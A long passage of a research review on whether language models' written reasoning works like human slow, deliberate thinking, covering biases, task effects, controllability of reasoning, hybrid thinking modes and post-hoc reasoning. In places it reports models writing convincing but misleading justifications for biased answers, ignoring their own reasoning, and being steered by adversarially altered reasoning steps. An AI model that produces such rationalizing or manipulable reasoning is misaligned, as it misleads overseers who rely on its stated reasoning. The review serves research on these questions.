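| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | People invest more in a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.070 |
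| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | A loss counts for more than an equal gain | −0.586 |

Only anchoring and framing were statistically reliable after a correction for the number of tests. Loss aversion had the largest average, but the five items varied so much that its interval ran from −0.914 to +0.031.

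These reversals weaken the experiment as a test of whether reasoning overrides the first answer. Dual-process theory predicts that deliberation will weaken an intuitive bias, but for five of the six biases the models showed no human-like bias to weaken. Kraishan suggests that a negative score for loss aversion may mean that a model chose the option with the higher expected value, which is hardly an error. In Claude Haiku and GPT-5.1, reasoning moved the scores slightly further from the human direction. The measure also does not account for direction, so random variation between samples counts as bias and could hide a small improvement.

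The reversals may also depend on the questions and the generation of models. The benchmark's creators had found biases in the same direction as people's. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that the older Claude 3 Opus gave human-like, irrational answers to four of six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles.

The remaining bias, anchoring, was human-like, but it didn't reliably weaken as the models reasoned more. Reasoning helped more in a small test in which Yang and colleagues added a sentence to mathematics questions suggesting a randomly chosen wrong answer. The suggestion lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39 to 8 percent when it answered directly, and from 62 to 40 percent when it reasoned. A model can check a suggested answer to a mathematics problem by working the problem out, but it can't check most management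 estimates that way, which might explain why reasoning did less to correct them.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The instruction lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items and in five of the seven models, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .057). With only five items, a test that counts how many improved cannot reach the .05 threshold, because even if all five improve, *p* = .063. The effect was also small, lowering the score by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect. Bini and colleagues likewise found only a modest benefit from telling older models, including GPT-4, to think like a rational investor.

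The study also used only five items per bias, too few to establish most of the effects, and took them all from one benchmark. None of the models was among the leading ones of late 2026. The amount of reasoning varied little, since only Claude Haiku's grew much with the limit, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest setting. The results therefore don't rule out that much longer reasoning would help, or that reasoning would help stronger models.

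### When intuition points the wrong way

Another test uses real findings that surprise most people. For example, in one well-known study, daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) gave four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) 40 published findings about the effects of policies, of which 21 were counter-intuitive and 13 obvious. Each model received each finding with five different prompts, and each prompt was run ten times, for a total of 8,000 trials.

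The harder questions asked whether a policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. On these, adding a prompt to think step by step to the plain question raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the finding was obvious, but by only 13.8 points (from 70.0 to 83.8 percent) when it was counter-intuitive. The study concludes that written reasoning only partly inhibits a model's intuitions.

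Some of the errors do look like stubborn intuitions. When the right answer was an increase, 72 percent of the wrong answers were a decrease. A majority vote over ten attempts barely helped on the counter-intuitive cases, so the models were repeating the same mistakes. Across all models and prompts, only 39 percent of answers to the daycare case were right, even though the experiment is famous.

But across the five prompts, the models got 68 percent of the obvious cases right and 69 percent of the counter-intuitive ones. If their first answers had followed human intuition, they should have done much better on the obvious cases, so reasoning must have been correcting some other kind of mistake there. Three people who also judged which findings were counter-intuitive agreed only moderately with each other. The plain question also didn't tell the models to answer immediately, so they may have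 reasoned in writing before answering it. GPT-5.2 got 94.5 percent of the harder counter-intuitive questions right across all prompts, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-4.1, so the difficulty may be disappearing in newer models.

The shopping experiment by Halimeh and colleagues shows reasoning weakening a default more clearly. The simulated shoppers had an estimated 92 percent chance of keeping a preselected product with reasoning off and an 86 percent chance with reasoning set to high. Most of the change came from the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it. Because there were two products, each preselected equally often, 48 percent means the preselection had almost no effect.

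Reasoning had the opposite effect when a label identified one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The estimated chance of choosing that product rose from 96 to 98 percent, and in GPT-5.4-mini the rate rose from 91 to 99 percent. Halimeh and colleagues interpret this as greater susceptibility to social influence. The change may also have been sensible, because customer satisfaction is a reason to choose a product and preselection is not. Reasoning could produce both results if it helps a model use relevant information.

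The trick questions also provide some evidence that written reasoning overrides the first answer. ChatGPT-4's results when Hagendorff and colleagues told it not to explain suggest that its written reasoning prevented the tempting mistake on about one arithmetic question in ten. On most of the others, it didn't make that mistake even without written reasoning.

### Tasks where reasoning helps and tasks where it hurts

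Written reasoning helps most with mathematics and symbol manipulation. Sprague and colleagues found little or no benefit on most other benchmarks, according to the summary in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026). Halimeh and colleagues checked that their reasoning setting worked by having models count the letters in words, a simple symbolic task. Accuracy across the six models rose from 80.3 to 99.3 percent, with most of the improvement on invented words, whose letter counts a model couldn't have memorised.

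In the MMLU results of Yang and colleagues, the effect of reasoning varied by subject. Averaged over the same 15 models, reasoning raised scores by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in psychology and sociology, and lowered scores by 3.0 points in political science, where ten of the models did worse. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 47 to 84 percent in elementary mathematics but fell from 85 to 77 percent in US foreign policy.

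Yang and colleagues suggest that a model often gets a factual question wrong because it doesn't know the fact, and reasoning can't supply it. Further steps only give the model chances to abandon a right answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* proposes more generally that extra reasoning is useful when one can tell which intermediate conclusions are reliable, and otherwise mostly adds noise. This fits the results fairly well, since a step in arithmetic is much easier to check than a step in an argument about foreign policy.

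Human psychology offers another way to find tasks where reasoning might hurt. People recognise a face less well after describing it in words, for example. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse. Reasoning also hurt the models on three of them:

- judging whether a string of letters follows the hidden rules of an artificial grammar, which people learn from examples without being able to state the rules
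- recognising a face among others that fit similar descriptions
- learning to classify items when some are exceptions to the general pattern

The largest reported gap was 36.3 percentage points, between OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, reasoning left the models' performance unchanged or improved it on the other three tasks, which were spotting a logical inconsistency, judging how far a glass can tilt before water spills, and combining many features into one decision. Liu and colleagues had expected a human weakness to carry over to models only if its cause also applied to them. Combining many features, for instance, strains a person's working memory, but a model can keep the whole list in its prompt.

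In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models recognise what a speaker meant when the literal meaning was misleading. But it made them worse at some questions about everyday physics and at trick questions that depend on which part of a sentence a word applies to. In these cases, the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

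*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports a larger drop on stories that require tracking what one character believes about another's beliefs. Accuracy for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, fell from 84 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69 percent at the highest. Qwen3-8B scored 56 percent without reasoning and 48 percent with it.

Some of that drop may have occurred because models ran out of tokens before they could answer. Where possible, the researchers limited each model's reasoning and answer together to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,000 tokens of English. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose to 71 percent. This would be expected if many of its longer attempts had never reached an answer, although the shorter reasoning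 may also have been better.

Qwen3-32B did better on these stories with reasoning, but it also got many questions wrong that it answered correctly without reasoning. On the most complex stories, it answered 58 questions correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning, and 39 only without it, a net gain of ten questions.

Reasoning can reinforce a first belief. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples from a system where one model decides when to search the web or run code. Without thinking, the model sent a neutral search query and found the answer, but with thinking, it settled on a guess and rewrote the query to confirm it. In other cases, it did a calculation itself that it should have given to the code tool, or treated a document as unavailable without trying to find it.

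Even on tasks where some reasoning helps, a model can reason for too long. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that build up from step to step, at a rate that depends on how hard each step is. The paper itself attributes it to the limited capacity of the attention mechanism, the part of a model that retrieves information from earlier text.

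### Models trained towards either style

The experiments so far compare prompts, settings or different models. Ziabari and colleagues instead trained copies of the same model to prefer one style of answer or the other. Their training data contained 2,000 questions, each with a System 1 answer and a System 2 answer. For example, when the question is whether a fasting diet is effective, the System 1 answer is that it obviously is because celebrities on the diet look great, while the System 2 answer takes into account scientific evidence and long-term health.

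The researchers used two training methods, DPO and SimPO, both of which make a model more likely to produce a preferred answer than a rejected one. The table shows the accuracy of the Llama-3-8B versions on two tests of simple arithmetic (AddSub and SingleEq) and two of common sense (CSQA and StrategyQA).

| Version | AddSub | SingleEq | CSQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 67.6% |
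| System 2, DPO | 89.9% | 94.4% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| System 2, SimPO | 90.1% | 94.5% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
| System 1, DPO | 80.8% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| System 1, SimPO | 80.5% | 87.4% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The System 1 versions' advantage in common sense is much less certain than the System 2 versions' advantage in arithmetic. System 1 training raised the original model's scores on the common-sense tests by at most 1.4 percentage points. The largest gap on those tests came from the System 2 version trained with DPO, which lost 6.7 points on StrategyQA. The System 2 version trained with SimPO lost only 0.2 points, so the DPO version's loss may be due more to the training method than to careful reasoning.

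Surprisingly, training on questions about diets and job interviews changed arithmetic scores. The System 2 versions wrote more when giving their final answers, even though both versions were trained on answers of about the same length. They also used more hedging words such as "might" and "possibly", while the System 1 versions committed to an answer sooner on common-sense questions. The extra writing probably helped with arithmetic, where each step can build on the last.

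Reasoning therefore helps on some tasks and hurts on others, even within a single model, though the gains in mathematics are much larger and better established than most of the losses. The losses may also depend on how well a model reasons. Among the models that Yang and colleagues tested, Phi-4 gained from reasoning in all 13 subject areas, and QwQ in every area except political science. The loss on the artificial-grammar task is more likely to persist as models reason better, because putting the problem into words hurts people there too. Even if some losses do persist, that wouldn't prove that there are two processes, since extra steps of a single process could help on one task and add errors on another.

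## Whether written reasoning can be steered or switched off

People can direct their slow, or Type 2, thinking. If a model's chain of thought is the counterpart of that thinking, instructions should be able to change how the reasoning is written, what it assumes and whether it happens at all. Most tests of this used open models from 2024 and 2025, partly because developers of the leading closed models don't release the full reasoning.

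### Instructions about how to write the reasoning

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions about the reasoning:

- use only a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with an exact phrase
- write in JSON, a format for structured data
- use only capital letters
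- use no commas

A program (or, for instructions about language, a language detector) scored each piece of reasoning 1 if it followed the instruction and 0 if it didn't, and the compliance score is the average.

On average, the six models followed the instruction in their thinking 15.6 percent of the time. When the instruction applied instead to the reasoning in the visible answer, which a model writes after it finishes thinking, they followed it 57.3 percent of the time. The best model, Qwen3-235B, complied 25 percent of the time in its thinking and 79 percent in its answers. No model wrote its thinking in JSON or in capitals.

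Even 15.6 percent overstates how well the models followed instructions. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, which a model would normally use for an English question. The researchers also set the word limit so that about a fifth of ordinary responses would meet it. A model unaffected by the instructions could therefore score about 8 percent. The clearest evidence of a model following instructions came from DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned in the requested language every time.

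A model's reasoning is text, so it makes sense to tell a model to reason without commas, though this would be an odd test of a person's control over their thinking because they wouldn't know how to comply. The same models obeyed much more often when writing for the user. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, because reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and puts little weight on how the reasoning looks.

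More training improved compliance. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on 238 examples of reasoning rewritten to follow instructions. Its compliance rose from 11 to 27 percent, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77 to 73 percent. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44 percent and accuracy fell to 68 percent. The loss may have come, as the researchers believe, from training on questions unlike those in the test.

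A simpler remedy was to tell a model its reasoning had broken the rule and have it try again. This raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but partly because second attempts were often shorter and so met the word limit.

### Whether better reasoners obey less

The drop in GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy might suggest a trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue for such a trade-off in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, contains 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions about the response, such as its language, length or last sentence. They tested 23 open models, and the best at following instructions, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 51 percent of the problems.

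Comparisons between these models don't support a trade-off between following instructions and solving mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B was also one of the best at mathematics, solving 71 percent of the problems without instructions. The least obedient model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, followed all the instructions on 8 percent of the problems and solved 44 percent without them.

The evidence for a trade-off comes from changing one model at a time. The table shows the results when Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason in several ways, with accuracy averaged over mathematics benchmarks.

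| Training | Followed all instructions | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating long reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The format reward was a small bonus for marking where the reasoning began and ended. A model trained with it became much better at mathematics and kept most of its original obedience to instructions. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to make a model much less obedient, although the most accurate versions did lose more obedience.

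The three models that Fu and colleagues examined also followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer. But models both write more and follow instructions less often on harder problems. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers made a 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On easy problems, the share of instructions it followed fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight. The researchers think the instruction loses influence as more text separates it from the answer.

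### Reasoning that returns to a familiar puzzle

Instructions about commas or capitals don't change the answer to a problem, so a stricter test of control is whether a model's reasoning follows a condition that does. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual method no longer worked.

One of them is Fibonacci's puzzle about rabbits. A newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, as do all its descendants. The number of pairs in a month is the number alive the month before, plus one new pair for each pair old enough to breed, which is the number alive two months before:

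*F*(*n*) = *F*(*n* − 1) + *F*(*n* − 2)

In the original rabbit problem, the monthly number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is still one pair in the twelfth month. A model without extended reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model rejected the literal meaning of the condition as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

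The full set contains 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. Four of the models could run with thinking on or off. The table gives their accuracy on the puzzles and on the problems taken from AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Model | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | AIME, thinking off | AIME, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
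| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |

Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, even with thinking off, so the table compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with direct answers.

Each row compares a model with itself, which helps because comparisons between different models can mislead. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a case in which separately trained reasoning models had scored far below chat models on a conversational quality it calls warm restraint. When the researchers switched thinking on and off in 11 models, none scored significantly lower with it on.

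With thinking on, Qwen3-32B got most of the puzzles wrong even though it usually recognized the altered condition. Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took the condition into account. On the puzzles, 96 percent of responses passed this check with thinking on and 84 percent with it off. Of those that passed, only 38 percent reached the right answer with thinking on, compared with 74 percent with it off.

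The researchers also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and the altered problem. Accuracy held up until about 40 percent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. That share grew as the reasoning went on in cases that ended in a wrong answer. Stopping Qwen3-32B early therefore raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems, but it greatly lowered accuracy on the originals.

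| Thinking allowed | Altered problems correct | Original problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No early stop | 30% | 73% |

Errors in the answer key may exaggerate the effect on the mathematics problems. One problem asks for every real *x* such that (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. Multiplying out gives *x* = 3 or *x* = −1, and the key gives both as solutions, but *x* = −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. A model that takes the time to check its solutions, and so answers only 3, would be marked wrong.

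Another problem places the numbers 1 to 9 in (*abc* − *def*)/*ghi*, with six consecutive numbers on top, and asks for the smallest positive value. The answer key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is 1/84, which is smaller. The paper prints only six mathematics problems as samples, and these are two of them. The puzzles have much simpler answers and are better evidence that long reasoning can return to a familiar pattern.

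An altered puzzle may also be confusing for reasons other than its familiarity. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) controls for this by moving the altered puzzle to a new setting. One example retells an altered version of the classic chameleon puzzle with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and asks whether everyone can end up supporting the same team. When fans of two different teams meet, both become fans of the third. Everyone can end up supporting Chelsea, because each Spurs fan can meet a different Arsenal fan. If a model solves this version but fails the same problem about chameleons, the familiar wording caused the failure.

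More reasoning doesn't always make this problem worse. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 27 percent of one set of altered problems at low reasoning effort and 39 percent at high effort. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports that with longer reasoning, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted distraction but relied too much on how a problem was framed.

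People also sometimes keep using a method that has worked before even though the problem has changed, which *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) describes as the Einstellung effect. Psychologists don't conclude from this that people aren't deliberating, and Evans and Stanovich still count carefully applying the wrong rule as Type 2 thinking. The habit also doesn't require long reasoning, since models with thinking off looked for a trick in about half of the plain questions in the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues.

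### Changing the reasoning partway through

Researchers can add text to the reasoning itself instead of relying on an instruction at the start. Fu and colleagues repeated the original instructions at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed all the instructions on 59 percent of the problems, up from 44 percent, but its accuracy fell from 70 to 64 percent.

In Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of individual instructions followed rose only from 32 to 33 percent, while accuracy fell from 52 to 30 percent. The interruption itself may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length at the same point would show how much.

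Jang and colleagues told the model that the question contained no typing errors and that it must follow the question as written. The best of three versions of this instruction raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30 to 43 percent, and the other two raised it to 36 and 38 percent. Accuracy on the original problems changed by no more than 3 points. The instruction did steer the reasoning, but even the best version only brought the model back to its score with thinking off.

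Changing a step steers the content of written reasoning more directly than adding a reminder does. The evidence from ordinary mathematics is weak. *Adversarial Context Reasoning Brittleness*, a description of a security weakness by the software vendor Promptfoo, gives the example of a partial solution in which someone has changed 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8. According to Promptfoo, models carry such errors through to a wrong answer, even on problems they normally solve, and stronger reasoning models are more easily misled. The company attributes this to training that rewards correct answers only when the earlier text is sound, so that models never learn to recover from a bad step.

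If that is right, reasoning models trust the wrong text. They question a user's clear statement that the rabbits are permanently infertile, yet accept a false line of subtraction in a partial solution. Accepting the false line would make the reasoning easy to steer, but hardly in the way that people steer their own thinking, since a person can suppose that 10 − 1 is 8 and still know that it isn't. (Researchers also corrupt steps for another purpose, to find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all.)

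*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) presents a method that changes the model's internal state instead of its text. When it detects a sudden spike in that state, which it treats as a turning point in the reasoning, it pushes the model in a different direction. The method consistently improved accuracy on the altered puzzles from Jang and colleagues. It can't help if the model finishes before any spike appears, which typically happens when the familiar pattern is exceptionally strong or the reasoning was badly wrong from the start.

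### What happens when thinking is off

Many current models are hybrids that can answer with or without a separate block of thinking. In Qwen3, for instance, the user adds a "think" or "no think" marker to the question, and the thinking block stays empty when thinking is off. Developers create the two modes by training the model on examples of both kinds of response, each with its marker.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that the switch works imperfectly. The table compares Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that has no thinking mode.

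| Model | MATH-500 correct | Tokens per answer | AIME correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 93% | 4,384 | 63% | 11,395 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 83% | 958 | 24% | 4,062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 703 | 7% | 1,729 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote more than the older model, and sometimes stopped to correct itself with words such as "wait" and "hmm". The researchers call this leakage. They counted only 646 such words across all the MATH-500 answers, compared with 83,703 when thinking was on.

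They also had another model judge the answers of three Qwen3 models with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the answers. Switching thinking off therefore empties the thinking block but doesn't stop the model from reasoning in its answer. Some of that reasoning was requested, since the example the paper prints begins by asking the model to reason step by step.

To find out how training affects leakage, the researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One learned only from examples without thinking, and another, the hybrid, learned from examples with and without it. On MATH-500 with thinking off, the first wrote 430 tokens per answer and got 53 percent right, while the hybrid wrote 2,971 tokens and got 77 percent right. Much of the hybrid's advantage probably came from reasoning that turning thinking off was meant to prevent.

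Using more training examples reduced leakage, as did taking the examples with and without thinking from different questions and including a larger share without thinking. Training on thinking alone before introducing the two modes also led to much shorter answers with thinking off than mixing both modes from the start.

Wang and colleagues' final recipe combined 140,000 examples with this two-stage order. On MATH-500 with thinking off, it cut the average answer from 1,085 to 585 tokens and the count of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. On a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU, answers with thinking off shrank from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81 to 61 percent, which contradicts the researchers' claim that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes.

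### Giving each mode its own weights

Leakage might persist because both modes use the same weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), much the same team, tested this idea in *Path-Lock Expert*. In each layer, they duplicated the part that follows the attention mechanism and processes each token separately, making one copy for responses with thinking and one for responses without it. The rest of the model is shared. The marker in the prompt selects one copy for the whole response. During training, each example updates only the copy for its mode, of the two copies.

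The researchers applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared the result with an ordinary version trained on the same data. On AIME with thinking off, the number of words such as "wait" fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, and answer length fell from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens. Accuracy rose from 35 to 45 percent. With thinking on, accuracy was about the same in both versions.

An answer of 4,101 tokens is still a long piece of reasoning. The new design removed signs of hesitation more reliably than it removed reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the divided version of Qwen2.5-7B never used words such as "wait" with thinking off, but its answers averaged 3,857 tokens, compared with 2,910 for the ordinary version.

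Qwen3-4B-Instruct's developers released it as a non-thinking model, but in the tests for *Path-Lock Expert* it wrote an average of 9,932 tokens per AIME problem. It got 63 percent right, close to the 68 percent that the hybrid Qwen3-4B scored with thinking on. Neither a "thinking off" setting nor a model's name guarantees a direct answer, so an experimenter who wants one has to restrict what the model can write.

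### Two modes or a dial

If thinking on and thinking off were two separate kinds of process, there should be little between them. Researchers can look for intermediate cases by controlling how long a model reasons. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) started with the opening word of a response, which looked like a switch between short and long reasoning. They sorted the responses of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to MATH-500 problems by length. The 100 shortest averaged 263 tokens and tended to open with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and tended to open with "Okay" or "Alright".

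The model might write short responses only because the questions are easy, so the researchers forced it to begin its thinking with "To" on every question in four benchmarks. Its responses became 5.4 times shorter on average, and it kept about 60 percent of its accuracy. The responses of a 32-billion-parameter version became 3.3 times shorter, and it kept 68 percent of its accuracy.

After "To", the model also worked straight through the problem, without its usual planning and repeated checking. The researchers don't know why one word has this effect. DeepSeek made these models by training Qwen models further on R1's long reasoning, so the short style may be left over from Qwen's earlier training.

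Lin and colleagues then looked for a control that could take intermediate values. They collected a short and a long correct response to each of many mathematics questions, and compared the model's internal state partway into the two. From these differences they extracted one main direction, *v*, which points from slow thinking towards fast. While the model wrote a new response, they added a multiple of that direction to its internal state *h* at every token:

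*h* ← *h* + α*v*

A positive α should speed up the reasoning, and a negative α should slow it down. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Faster (α = 4) | Unchanged | Slower (α = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4% (10,943) | 52.5% (12,451) | 55.4% (15,145) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.8% (8,000) | 69.2% (10,680) | 73.8% (14,255) |
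| QwQ-32B | 76.2% (12,192) | 76.7% (13,627) | 78.7% (15,192) |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% (14,131) | 75.0% (14,754) | 75.4% (15,910) |

The smaller differences in accuracy could easily be chance, because this set has only 30 problems. Response length changed in the expected direction in all four models, though speeding up Qwen3-8B shortened its responses by only about 4 percent. Slowing the reasoning down did more than add text. When the researchers appended "Wait" to make the models continue, the responses grew longer but accuracy on AIME did not improve.

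They also varied α within a response. They treated a large difference between the predictions of a model's early layers and its final layer as a sign that the current step was difficult. The method slowed the model down at those steps and let it speed up elsewhere. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points, with 8.6 percent fewer tokens.

These results look gradual, though they don't show whether the model has a range of reasoning styles or only two. Lin and colleagues describe a spectrum, with more checking and backtracking as α falls. But they found the direction by contrasting short responses with long ones, so it would connect the two styles whether or not the model normally uses anything in between. The smooth change in average length is also inconclusive, as it was in the training experiment by Ziabari and colleagues, because α might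 only change how often the model uses each style.

The lengths of individual responses to the same question would be more informative. If the model has two modes, the lengths should form two clusters, and changing α should move responses from one cluster to the other. They should form a single cluster that shifts as a whole if reasoning varies continuously instead.

Two clusters could still be a product of training. Developers of hybrid models train them on two sets of examples, one with long thinking and one without, and *Path-Lock Expert* also gives each set its own weights. A clean separation in such a model would show that engineers can build two modes into a network, but not that language models divide their thinking in two without that training.

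## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Even a model that follows every instruction about how to reason might settle on an answer in a single forward pass, while reading the question, and then write a chain of thought that leads to that answer. If this always happened, models would have no counterpart to Type 2 thinking, because the written reasoning would only justify a fast judgement.

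In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where a model settles on its answer before it writes its reasoning. They recount that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models justify biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. They also cite Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger models sometimes ignore their own reasoning when they answer.

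Researchers test for post-hoc reasoning in three main ways. They interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer, look for the answer in the model's internal activations, or put mistakes into the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

### Forcing an answer partway through

To interrupt a model, an experimenter cuts off a chain of thought the model has already written, then adds the marker that ends the thinking and the opening words of an answer. The model completes the answer. Cutting before the first sentence gives A₀, the answer with no reasoning. Cutting after the first sentence gives A₁, cutting after the second gives A₂, and so on. If A₀ matches every later answer, the reasoning did not change the answer.

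*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method on five open reasoning models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 percent of questions, and when it did, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The table shows how often three of the models kept the same answer throughout, not counting brief changes that soon reversed.

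| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 73% | 64% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 80% | 97% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 24% | 38% | 15% |

The overall figure of 32 percent depends heavily on this mix of tasks. Reasoning almost never changed which tool Qwen3-4B chose, but changed about three-quarters of the model's math answers.

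A₀ is a direct answer, so the table shows how often reasoning changed the answer, which is close to what Yang and colleagues measured when they counted corrections and spoilings. An unchanged answer doesn't necessarily show that the model had settled on it before reasoning, because a pure guess among four options will match the eventual answer a quarter of the time.

An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. On three much harder benchmarks, including problems from AIME 2026, Datta and colleagues found that 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning came after the answer last changed. The earlier reasoning may still have produced the answer, and the later reasoning may have been useful too. Checking a sum is useful even when the total is right, because the check could have caught a mistake.

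Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, gave three open models problems in mathematics, logic and science. To keep only questions where reasoning helps, they discarded every case in which the model was right without reasoning. They then forced the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer.

Confidence usually stayed near its starting level and then jumped. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that causes the largest jump the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 reached this boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

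A model whose confidence jumps suddenly may still have calculated its answer rather than guessed it. Many calculations give no answer until the last step, so confidence should jump when the model completes that step. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b also often gave other answers with some confidence and then dropped them. On one set of mathematics problems, its reasoning was more than twice as long when it dropped answers in this way (688 tokens, compared with 306).

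### Reading the answer from internal activations

A model's internal activations might contain an answer before the model would give it if interrupted. To check, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the model's behaviour.

Cox and colleagues built a simple probe for questions with two possible answers. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token before the reasoning began, then waited to see which answer the model gave. They averaged the states that led to "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

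*w* = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question, the more closely the model's state points in the direction *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. The table shows the results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B.

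| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe's AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
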